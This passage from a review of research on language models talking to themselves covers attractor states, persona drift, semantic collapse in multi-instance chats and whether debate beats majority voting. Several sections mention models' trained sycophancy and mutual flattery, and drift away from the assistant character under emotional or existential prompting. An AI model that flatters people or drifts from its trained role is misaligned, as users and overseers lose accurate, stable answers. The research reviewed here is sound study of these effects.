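With r = 1.1, the trait is about 17 times stronger after 30 turns. If it affected 5 per cent of the sentences at first, it would now affect 87 per cent. With r = 0.9, the trait falls to about 4 per cent of its original strength.

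The same formula suggests why ordinary users might never see the trait. Two instances of one model multiply it by the same factor, while a person usually weakens it by turning the conversation to other things. If the model multiplies the trait by 1.1 and the person by 0.8, each exchange of two messages multiplies it by 0.88. After 30 messages, about 15 per cent of it is left.

Multiplication by a constant factor cannot be the whole story, though. A trait cannot fill more than all of the text, so the growth has to stop. The opinions that Ko and Geiping tracked levelled off too. A slightly different rule fits this better. Suppose each turn keeps a share r of the trait and adds a fixed amount c:

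sₜ₊₁ = r × sₜ + c

If r is below 1, the strength settles at c/(1 − r). With r = 0.9 and c = 1, it settles at 10 whether it started at 0 or 50. This keeps Alexander's idea that a small push builds up over many turns, and also explains why one model's conversations end similarly even when they start differently.

Alexander does not measure the bias, which weakens his theory. Kyle Fish of Anthropic says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that he had expected the bliss state to require much more steering than it did, which fits the idea of a built-in bias. But a bias inferred only from how conversations end explains little, because one could invent a suitable bias for any ending. A fair test would measure the bias in single replies and use it to predict where conversations go. The theory also does not explain why a conversation might end in one sentence repeated word for word.

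### Two assistants and no user

Chat training may cause the bias, because it teaches a model to answer requests, and a free self-dialogue contains none. In the February 2026 conversations published as *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the two instances of GPT-5.2 that drew up the "Growth Contract" both acted like consultants waiting for a client.

Training could also explain the mutual praise. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally trace models' habit of agreeing with and flattering users to training on human ratings. When both sides have this habit, each compliment makes another more likely. But a conversation can settle into a fixed pattern without much agreement. Grok 4.1 had the lowest agreement score of the models, 0.123, and its conversations still ended in a region of their own.

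A related idea is persona drift, in which a model gradually leaves the assistant character that its developer trained it to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and prophet, while answering 240 questions, and recorded its activations. They also recorded them when the model answered as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

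v = (average activation as assistant) − (average activation across roles)

The further a reply's activations lie in the direction of v, the more the model is acting as its usual assistant.

Lu and colleagues followed this position through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The three models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before.

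This suggests how drift could reinforce itself in a self-dialogue. A person can bring a drifting model straight back by asking for a checklist, but in a self-dialogue the latest "user" message comes from an instance that may be drifting too. Opus 4's instances also soon chose to discuss consciousness and their own existence, which are the topics that cause drift.

When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, both models wrote in a mystical, poetic style, which also looks similar to how Claude's self-dialogues end. However, none of these conversations was a self-dialogue, Claude was not among the models, and pushing activations may not reproduce what happens in a conversation. In a closer test, which Ko and Geiping cite, Li and others (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

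A rival explanation is that models fall back on habits from before their chat training. On this view, the assistant character is shallow and lasts only while a user's requests sustain it. Maiti and colleagues provide some support, since their two base models looped without instructions or any training as assistants. Lu and colleagues provide some too. When they pushed the activations of base models toward the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a spiritual purpose. So the contrast between helper and mystic existed before chat training, and a model that stops acting as a helper may drift toward acting as a mystic.

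Other evidence fits the rival explanation less well. The saved Olmo models shared the same earlier training, yet their conversations ended differently from stage to stage. The loops of polite offers also exaggerated the assistant's manner, and Claude's favourite topics changed from one version to the next. Chat training does not seem necessary for conversations to collapse, but it strongly affects what they collapse into.

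### No new input and no end

In self-dialogue without outside input, no person changes the subject and no test result shows that a plan has failed, but the program keeps requesting replies. So even a small chance of entering a loop at each turn adds up to a large chance over the whole conversation.

A model with two states, normal and looping, makes this concrete. Suppose a normal conversation enters a loop with probability a = 0.05 per turn, and a looping one returns to normal with probability b = 0.005. Then

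P(entered a loop by turn 30) = 1 − (1 − a)³⁰ = 0.79

long-run share of turns in a loop = a/(a + b) = 0.91

Normal talk lasts 20 turns on average and a loop lasts 200, so 79 per cent of conversations have entered a loop by turn 30, and in the long run 91 per cent of all turns are inside one. If leaving a loop were as easy as entering one, the long-run share would fall to 50 per cent, so the difficulty of leaving matters as much as the chance of entering. Stopping early also helps, because only 30 per cent of conversations would have entered a loop by turn 7, roughly when Opus 4's instances ended their conversations if they could.

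These probabilities are invented, and real ones would not stay constant. If repetition reinforces itself, b shrinks as a loop continues, so the conversation becomes less likely to recover. Outside input would help mainly by raising b.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to redirect a loop. He fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted text partway through and checked which group of similar endings the run fell into. When the loop kept adding to a transcript, about 40 tokens of well-matched text made half the runs end in a different group from an undisturbed run with the same start. But two undisturbed runs from the same start ended in different groups 35 per cent of the time, and inserting text raised that rate by at most about 32 percentage points.

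Lasting change took more text, and the text had to stay in the context. When the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens moved 36 per cent of runs out of their original group for good. When it kept the full history, 400 tokens moved about half of the runs, and 1,500 tokens moved 75 to 80 per cent. Repeating one passage worked less well than inserting varied passages of the same total length. Kaplanski's measure doesn't record whether the runs that moved ended up anywhere better.

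Isolation alone does not make a model loop. The data-processing inequality, a theorem, limits how much information a closed process can add, but it does not imply that the process must repeat itself. QwQ-32B also received no outside input while it worked on the contest problems, often for thousands of tokens, and 96 per cent of its attempts at temperature zero did not loop. It had a question to answer and could stop once it had answered it. Two instances in a free conversation have no question to answer and no way to stop, unless they set themselves a task and the program lets them finish.

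## Can better prompts, more randomness or more instances prevent the collapse?

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to keep self-dialogue varied by removing possible causes of collapse, such as repetition, chat training and a lack of outside input. They tested 13 changes on instances that talked without a task, and none reliably widened the range of meanings while keeping the text coherent. But most of the tests were small, and a few of the changes could have lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to collapse.

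### Three instances in an empty space

In the standard set-up, three instances of one model acted in random order, round after round. The prompt gave each a name, told it that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules", and let it do anything. A referee, an instance of GPT-4-mini, judged whether each message addressed the others. If so, the program passed the message on, and each recipient wrote a reaction. Every instance could read the latest rounds and some older messages, which the program retrieved from a database. The conversation had no other input. The temperature was 0.9, and each message could be at most 200 tokens long.

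The main runs used five models: GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3, and Phi-4 from Microsoft. Each model had three runs of 1,000 rounds, for a total of 15 runs and about 104,000 messages.

Kong and colleagues cut each run into blocks of ten rounds and turned each block into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. If eₜ is the embedding of block t, its distance from the opening is

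D(t) = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The distance is 0 for identical texts and grows as their meanings diverge. Applying the same formula to matching blocks from two runs of one model gives the distance between runs.

Distance from the opening says little about how widely a conversation ranges. A conversation that moves to a remote topic and stays there gets a high score, while one that visits many topics close to its opening gets a low one. The Vendi score measures range more directly. It starts from a table of the cosines between all pairs of m passages. The eigenvalues of this table, scaled to add up to 1, are λ₁ to λₘ, and the score is

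V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ) / m

With ten passages, V is 0.1 if they all have the same embedding and 1 if their embeddings have nothing in common.

### What happened over 1,000 rounds

The last 500 rounds were, on average, only 0.192 from the opening. The distance rose early and then levelled off. In the second half of the runs it grew by about 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The instances still introduced 0.70 new words per 100 in the last 200 rounds, twice as many as random draws from the same word frequencies would produce.

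The levelling off is weak evidence of narrowing, because a conversation can keep changing without getting further from its opening. For example, two blocks that are each 0.192 from the opening are 0.347 from each other if they lie in unrelated directions. The Vendi score is more informative, and for short passages of equal length it fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third, a small but statistically significant drop.

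A topic model, which sorts texts by the words they contain, without embeddings, showed a clearer decline. The effective number of topics in a block, which gives less weight to topics that take up little of the text, fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The topics became more concentrated in all 60 versions of the model that Kong and colleagues tried.

The five models did not converge on one style or subject. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on separate, shorter runs to recognise which model had produced a text. In the long runs, the average probability it gave the correct model ranged from 0.72 for GPT-4-mini to 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.20 for guessing. This is better evidence of lasting differences between models than Ko and Geiping's basin separation score, which no model could fail. However, the classifier may recognise a model's style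 more than its choice of subject.

### Are people more varied?

Kong and colleagues gave each of six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit to groups of three instances and compared 20,000 tokens of the resulting conversation with 20,000 tokens of human comments. The average distance from the opening was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for the models. The Vendi score was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for the models. This score rose slightly during the human threads and fell slightly during the models' conversations.

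The models' 0.367 is nearly twice the 0.192 from the main runs, probably partly because this comparison used 200-token passages, which vary more than blocks of ten rounds. The 0.192 therefore cannot be compared with the human figure.

A larger comparison suggests that most of the gap arises because different people give more varied answers from the start than instances of one model do, rather than from collapse. The average distance between the first and second messages was 0.690 in 2,000 Reddit threads and 0.283 in the models' conversations. By message 92, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458. The gap was therefore wider at the second message, before feedback could have built up, than at message 92.

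Reddit threads also take in outside information. Commenters bring different experiences and can read the news between comments, and new people keep joining. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the human lead on distance only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.126, but no adjustment can remove the effect of what people learn elsewhere. A fairer human baseline would be three people talking in a room without news or visitors.

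### Thirteen attempts to keep the conversation varied

For most of the changes, each model did three runs of 200 rounds. The table shows how some of the changes affected the average distance from the opening, compared with the standard set-up. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Phi-4 |
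|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 2 | +0.007 | −0.089 | −0.047 | −0.145* |
| Instruction to vary | +0.019 | +0.089 | +0.050 | +0.058 |
| Fixed brainstorming roles | −0.024 | −0.040 | −0.106* | −0.112* |
| One instance | +0.049 | −0.004 | −0.071 | −0.061 |
| Five instances | −0.037 | +0.084 | −0.075 | −0.049 |
| AutoGen, another program for running the group | +0.067 | −0.008 | +0.082 | +0.200 |

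Raising the temperature makes the program draw likely words less often, but moderate temperatures did not reliably reduce the collapse. Going from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, yet its distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Its messages had turned into fragments of words, names and computer code, and one block of gibberish presumably gets much the same embedding as another.

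Another change discouraged repetition directly, by penalising tokens that would make Llama 3 8B's message resemble others from the previous three rounds. The vocabulary grew, but the average distance from the opening fell from 0.144 to 0.110 and the distance between runs halved. Discouraging repetition of recent messages was therefore not enough, though the model could still return to anything older than three rounds. Removing the database of older messages from GPT-4-mini's set-up did not help either, and made separate runs more alike. The instances could still read the latest rounds, so their output still fed back into their input.

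Prompts gave more ambiguous results. One prompt was an instruction to treat earlier messages as a blacklist and change at least three things each time, such as the topic, setting or format. With this prompt, the distance rose in all four models. The increase in GPT-4-mini was 0.089 from a baseline of about 0.12, which would be a large improvement if it were real. None of the four increases was statistically significant, but with only three runs per model the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The same applies to the increase of 0.200 for Phi-4 under AutoGen.

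Another prompt assigned fixed roles for a brainstorming session. One instance was to open new lines of research, one to criticise them, and one to keep several lines going. The conversations stayed closer to their opening, significantly so in two models. The prompt also gave the group a subject, AI research, which left less reason to move away from the opening, so this result may not mean the roles failed. The prompts that gave each instance its own personality, such as a storyteller or an analyst, have a similar problem. Separate runs became more alike in three of the four models, but every run used the same three characters.

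Mixing models did not help. In groups with one instance each of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, the distance from the opening hardly changed, and separate runs became somewhat more alike. Similarly, in paraphrasing experiments by Wang and colleagues, the wording kept alternating even when different models took turns.

Two further tests concerned habits that models acquire in chat training. One tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the other side believes. Kong and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's activations for agreeing and disagreeing answers, then pushed the activations away from agreement during the conversation. This cut the model's measured preference for agreeing answers by 58 per cent, but the conversation's distance from its opening barely changed. The push was also crude, and when asked whether 2 + 2 = 4, the model replied that it lacked the ability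 "to disagree or disagree".

The other test used Cydonia 24B and Noromaid 20B, two models that volunteers had modified to refuse fewer requests. Their conversations were no more varied. Together, the two tests suggest that collapse requires neither sycophancy nor training to refuse. Other parts of chat training could still cause it, because both modified models are built for role-play and still respond to a partner's messages. The lack of a user when two assistants talk could also be a cause.

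The most direct attempt was to train Qwen 7B for variety while it talked. At each step the model wrote six candidate messages, and the training rewarded those that differed most in meaning from recent rounds, the opening and the other instances' messages. The distance between runs rose by 0.259, the only significant gain on that measure from any change, but it rose because each run degenerated into repeating different nonsense. One run endlessly repeated "next step" in English and Chinese among scraps of code.

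The distance from the opening also rose, by 0.403, but almost all the gain came from an early jump. When measured from rounds 11 to 20 instead, the gain shrank to 0.094 and was no longer significant. The result also shows that text can score well on both distance measures without expressing any ideas.

### One instance shows the same slowdown

When a single instance read only its own earlier output, its distance from the opening again rose quickly and then slowed. The average distance did not differ significantly from that of a group of three in any of the four models. A second speaker is therefore not necessary for the slowdown and may not be its cause. Maiti and colleagues' study of two base models did not include this comparison.

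Adding instances had some effect. A single instance used a smaller vocabulary, and with GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4 its separate runs were significantly more alike than those of a group of three. But going from three instances to five did not reliably improve either distance measure. Groups of ten did no better, though cost limited those runs to 30 rounds.

### Do copying circuits drive the narrowing?

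Kong and colleagues suspect that models keep reusing whatever has already dominated the conversation. They ran Llama 3 8B on finished transcripts and examined its induction heads, the components that copy earlier sequences. They found 759 places where a token had appeared before and one particular token had usually followed it. The four strongest heads gave 21 per cent of their attention to earlier places where the usual token had followed, and 13 per cent to matched places where a different token had followed. The model ranked the usual token first in 61 per cent of cases. On average, its score was 3.92 higher than those of the alternatives, which makes it about 50 times as likely at a temperature of 1.

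The heads evidently helped the model copy, but that does not show that copying narrowed the conversation. Predicting the usual continuation makes sense in almost any text, and the heads' preference for it grew only modestly over the transcript. The researchers also did not switch the heads off to see whether the conversation would stay broader.

Kong and colleagues also found that common words outlasted rare ones. Of the words most common early in a run, 92 per cent were still in use at the end of 200 rounds, compared with 17 per cent of the rarest. They take this as a sign that feedback gradually eliminates unlikely words. But a rare word will often fail to reappear by chance, even if nothing about the conversation changes. To separate the two explanations, they would need to compare these figures with random draws, as they did for vocabulary growth.

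### What the measures and the set-up leave open

The comparisons of all 13 changes rely on one embedding program, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. As a check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated how similar 200 pairs of blocks were in meaning, without seeing the embedding distances. Their ratings fell as the distance grew, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The distances therefore reflect meaning in ordinary conversations, at least as other language models judge it. But all the pairs came from the standard runs, so the check does not cover the gibberish that some of the changes produced.

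A more serious limit is that no conversation had a problem to solve or a result to test. Solving a problem often requires narrowing the discussion. A group that spent 1,000 rounds on a single proof would also stay close to its opening, and would score badly even if it finished the proof. Kong and colleagues say they did not test whether groups of instances can produce new knowledge.

### Outside text has to stay

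One of the 13 changes interrupted the closed loop by adding unrelated passages to the prompts of GPT-4-mini instances every 30 rounds. This shifted the conversation for a while but did not lead to lasting variety. The disturbance was temporary by design, because the program never stored the passages in the instances' memory.

Kaplanski's experiments with GPT-4o mini suggest that insertions permanently move more runs when the program keeps the full history. He also used a stricter test than whether a run left its original group of endings. To pass, a run had to stay in the group it entered right after the insertion. When the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 16 per cent of runs passed, and lengthening the insertion to as much as 400 tokens did not raise the rate. With the full history, insertions had to reach about 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, for half the runs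 to pass.

Loops that keep only the latest output seemed much easier to redirect, but mostly because the inserted text replaced that output. When Kaplanski showed the model the insertion once without saving it as the new state, only 12 to 32 per cent of runs ended in a different group from the matching undisturbed runs. It is therefore unsurprising that Kong and colleagues' brief interruptions failed. Their result does not show that a relevant document or a test result that stayed in the history would also fail to redirect a conversation.

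### A model that changed the subject

Some models change direction without any outside text. The LessWrong post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between two instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that began with a single dot. They spent several messages discussing what it is like to be a language model. In the eighth message, one wrote that the exchange had become "almost too comfortable" and proposed writing a story. The story was about two beings who exchange damaged messages to try to recover something they have lost. The instances worked on it for six messages, thanked each other and ended by exchanging dots.

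The author regenerated the conversation from the eighth message five times. Both attempts with extended reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate thoughts before replying, turned to a joint creative project. Two of the three attempts without extended reasoning also did, but later. In the third, the instances assured each other that they were conscious, and then the conversation wound down. By contrast, in a conversation between the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the talk of cosmic comedy kept escalating until the end.

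One of the author's guesses is that training on programming tasks taught Sonnet 4.5 to abandon an approach that has stopped working, and that this habit carried over to conversation. Tests with other models gave this guess mixed support. Two instances of GPT-4o, given the same first seven messages, fell into a familiar loop, ending message after message with nearly the same question, which suggests that the model's training matters. But when Kimi K2 replaced one Claude instance, Kimi also proposed a break in the pattern at the eighth message, so something in the first seven may have prompted it. Kimi and Claude then played a series of word games, until they were exchanging only single palindromes such as "noon", "civic" and "radar".

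A handful of conversations is too few to separate the effects of training from those of the opening messages, and one change of subject doesn't show that a conversation will stay varied. Kong and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 5, a later model in the same line, among the five models in their main runs, and found no sign that more capable models collapsed less over 1,000 rounds.

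## Does debate between instances give better answers than asking one instance several times?

Since 2023, researchers have often tested multi-agent debate on questions with known answers to see whether talking makes a group of instances more accurate. Debate usually beats a single answer, but a majority vote over several independent answers usually does as well or better and uses less compute.

### The original procedure

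Most later studies test some version of the procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Several instances of a model answer a question without seeing one another's work.
2. A program pastes the other instances' answers and reasoning into each instance's context and asks for an updated answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 with the updated answers for a set number of rounds.
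4. If the instances still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

In one example, two instances were asked how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance correctly found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other set up the wrong equation and arrived at 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, it accepted the 140 rubies but subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds, which gave a total of 560. It adopted 595 only after another round.

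Du and colleagues mostly used three instances of gpt-3.5-turbo and two rounds of debate, with 100 problems per task. On arithmetic, a single instance got 67.0 per cent right, a majority vote among three got 69.0 per cent, and debate got 81.8 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the figures were 77.0, 81.0 and 85.0 per cent. In some debates every instance started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. In others, all the instances confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

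These results do not separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of extra computing. The vote counted three answers, while the debate produced at least six and also had the instances read one another's work. The debate's lead of 4 points on the word problems was about as large as the statistical error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, debate scored 71.1 per cent and a single instance 63.9 per cent. Du and colleagues reported no result for a vote on this exam, although multiple-choice answers are easy to count.

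### What a vote achieves without any talk

Suppose an instance is right 60 per cent of the time, and three instances make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The vote is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, even though the instances don't exchange messages. With nine independent instances, it is right 73.3 per cent of the time. If the three instances always gave identical answers, the vote would still be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single instance.

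A debate starts with the same independent answers as asking one instance several times, so it can make each participant more accurate without improving on a simple vote. If each of the three instances reads all the answers and adopts the most common one, its accuracy rises from 60 to 64.8 per cent, but a vote on the original answers would have given the same result.

Real instances fall between the independent and the identical case, because they share weights and therefore many errors. If ρ is the correlation between any two instances' errors, then, in a formula that Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) use in *Think More or Read More?*, n answers are worth

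n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, nine answers are worth only 1.8, and no number of answers is worth more than 2.

Voting also fails when a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one, because adding votes then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Debate could do better in this case, since one instance with a good argument might persuade a mistaken majority, while voting only counts answers.

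### Why talk may change nothing on average

Whether debate has this advantage depends on how instances respond to what they read. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, analysed a simple case. In their model, an instance holds a count for each possible answer, and a higher count means a stronger belief. It answers and updates as follows:

1. It draws a set of probabilities for the answers from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities that add up to 1. On average, each probability equals that answer's count divided by the total.
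2. It draws its answer according to these probabilities.
3. It reads the other instances' answers and adds 1 to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

Suppose an instance has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads one answer from another instance with the same belief. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

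0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

which is the same as before.

The general case works the same way. If an instance has a total count of S and a belief of p, and it reads n answers from instances whose average belief is q, its expected new belief is

(S × p + n × q) / (S + n)

This equals p whenever q equals p. Choi and colleagues prove that under this condition the belief in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. The belief can still rise or fall a lot in a single debate, but over many debates the changes average out to zero.

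The theorem therefore assumes that an instance's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds throughout a debate if all instances start with the same counts and read every answer, including their own, because they then all add the same numbers to their counts. Pairing a weak instance with a stronger one violates this assumption but does not necessarily help the pair. If an instance with counts of 3 and 2 and another with counts of 4 and 1 exchange one answer each, the weaker one's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633 and the stronger one's falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so their average stays at 0.7.

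The theorem covers only the average instance, but debate doesn't necessarily improve the group's final vote either. For example, if three instances each start with counts of 3 and 2, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time before any exchange. After each has read all three answers, the majority of their new answers is right 64.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls slightly because all three have now read the same answers, so a misleading first round affects them all.

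Step 3 is the weak point of the model because it counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. A correct solution may be easier to recognise than to find, as with a proof that anyone can check line by line. An instance that recognises it would give it more weight than a wrong answer, so its expected belief in the correct answer would rise. The theorem shows that debate adds nothing on average if right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, but experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

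### Tests of the theorem

Choi and colleagues tested debates among five instances of Qwen2.5 7B or of Llama 3.1 8B. The seven sets of questions included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds. Depending on the setup, each instance read the answers of all the other instances or only a few of them, or a central instance combined the answers.

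*PACE* drew on these experiments to rule out a gain from debating. A vote on the first answers beat the best form of debate by 3.1 points with Qwen and 2.5 points with Llama. Longer debates tended to do worse. For example, when all the Qwen instances read one another's responses, accuracy fell from 73.8 per cent after two rounds to 70.5 per cent after five.

With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over debate comes from arithmetic. The vote got 99 per cent of the arithmetic problems right, while a two-round debate got 76 per cent, less than a single instance's 81 per cent. On the other six sets, the vote and the two-round debate both averaged about 73 per cent. With Llama, the vote still led by about 2 points on those six. The experiments are good evidence that debate adds little to a vote, but weaker evidence that it does worse.

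The average accuracy of individual instances stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Any process in which corrections and new errors balance would give the same result, so this does not prove that instances update by counting answers. Debate easily beat the vote when the program kept every right answer fixed once it appeared, but that requires knowing the answers in advance.

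Results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B. The vote and the best debate scored within 0.1 points of each other on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and within 0.4 on GSM8K. When the instances played different professions, debate did slightly better than the vote on medical questions (84.2 against 82.4 per cent) but worse on GSM8K.

### The choice of opponent

An earlier paper, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), tested several debate methods and alternatives that needed less computation with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, and found that no method was best on all of them. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Du and colleagues' debate procedure scored 64 per cent and a majority vote scored 60 per cent. On the medical part of MMLU, the majority vote scored 78 per cent and the debate procedure 73 per cent. These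 are each method's best scores, which favours methods with many settings to try. Debate's results also depended heavily on its settings, so a version tuned on one set of questions could do poorly on another.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each method made about six calls per question. The paper also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a single instance to reason step by step. No debate method beat it in more than 20 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from one model was usually best.

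Other studies are more favourable to debate. *iMAD* (2025) reports that debate beat a single chain of thought by between 1.5 and 5.3 per cent, but used many more tokens. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), the standard debate procedure beat a single answer on most datasets and models, while versions that made instances argue against one another often did worse than a single answer. Both studies compared debate with a single answer, so their results are compatible with the finding that a vote does as well as debate.

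### Nine answers against nine answers

A fairer comparison lets both methods write the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) did this with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion weights. Three instances of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The paper compared the result with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each test had 100 questions. The table gives the average percentage of right answers across the models.

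| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on every test except arithmetic, where the models already made few mistakes. Debate and the vote differed significantly only on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where the vote did better. The instances wrote about the same number of tokens under both methods, but they processed 3.4 times as many in total during debate because they had to read one another's answers.

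In the transcripts, instances switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 per cent. Corrections outnumbered mistakes, so these debates did not behave exactly like a martingale. But this does not show that instances recognised better arguments. If the most common answer is usually right, instances that merely adopt it will also make more corrections than mistakes, and a majority vote already provides that benefit.

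Almost all the gain came from the first exchange. In ten teams of different models, average accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent before the exchange to 87.2 per cent after it, then stayed flat through five rounds. But across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 1.04 points lower than a vote over nine answers from the same three models.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that can make debate seem worse than it is. A server limits how many tokens a model can read and write in one call. Some debates grew so long that they left no room for a reply, so the instances returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. For one model, at least 93 per cent of final answers were empty in some debates between seven instances. Debate initially trailed the vote by 1.84 points across all team sizes. After the researchers reran the affected debates with a higher limit, the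 gap was 0.06 points.

### Equal limits on tokens

Comparing methods by the number of answers leaves out the length of those answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, May 2026) instead limited every method to 960 generated tokens per question. One instance could use them all on a single answer, or three voters could use 320 each. In the debate, two instances answered, criticised each other and made closing statements, and a moderator gave the verdict. The paper tested two small models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

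| Questions and model | One answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Voting won twice, and debate and the single answer won once each. Ministral's low score for voting on GSM8K may be due to the set-up, since Hu and colleagues suspect that the temperature of 0.7 was too high for its arithmetic. All methods had the same token limit, but on MuSiQue, where debate won, a typical debate generated more than 400 tokens and a typical vote fewer than 120.

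Even there, debate won only narrowly. Of Llama's 300 MuSiQue questions, debate got 47 right that the vote got wrong, and the vote got 37 right that debate got wrong. In 17 of the 47, all three voters had given the same wrong answer, so a program that held debates only when the voters disagreed would have missed them. The paper's summary gives this share as 66 per cent, but its breakdown gives 36 per cent. The higher figure is correct only if it includes questions on which only two of the three voters agreed.

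Always picking whichever of the three methods was right would raise accuracy on MuSiQue by about 14 points over the best single method for each model. Debate may not account for all of that gain, because any extra attempt, including another independent answer, raises the chance that at least one is right. Hu and colleagues did not test how much of the 14 points more voting would provide.

### The cost of reading

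Nguyen and colleagues examined what happens when reading and reasoning compete for the same space. If an instance can handle W tokens, the question takes q, each message from another instance takes m, and fixed instructions take c, then an instance in a group of n has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for reasoning. Suppose W is 2,000, the question and instructions together take 150, and each message takes 300. A voter then has 1,850 tokens in which to reason, but a debater in a group of five has only 650. If a typical solution takes 800 tokens, most debaters will run out of space before they reach an answer.

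One study compared voting and debate in 980 combinations of model, task, group size and token limit, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting scored at least as high as debate in 93 per cent of the combinations. It was significantly better in 57 per cent, debate was significantly better in 0.5 per cent, and the rest showed no significant difference. Tight token limits explain much of voting's advantage. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, voting led by 42 points at a limit of 1,200 tokens but by less than 1 point at 6,000, and its lead stayed negligible up to 32,000.

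With plenty of space for reasoning, debate did no better than voting, but not much worse. Nguyen and colleagues also measured whether reading another instance's answer improved accuracy when the space for reasoning stayed the same. In four combinations of model and task, the effects were small, and some were negative.

### One long line of thought

One instance could use the same token budget to think for longer instead of giving several answers. Tran and Kiela tested this with equal limits on thinking tokens, using Qwen3 30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-weight version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The questions came from MuSiQue and FRAMES, another set that requires combining facts.

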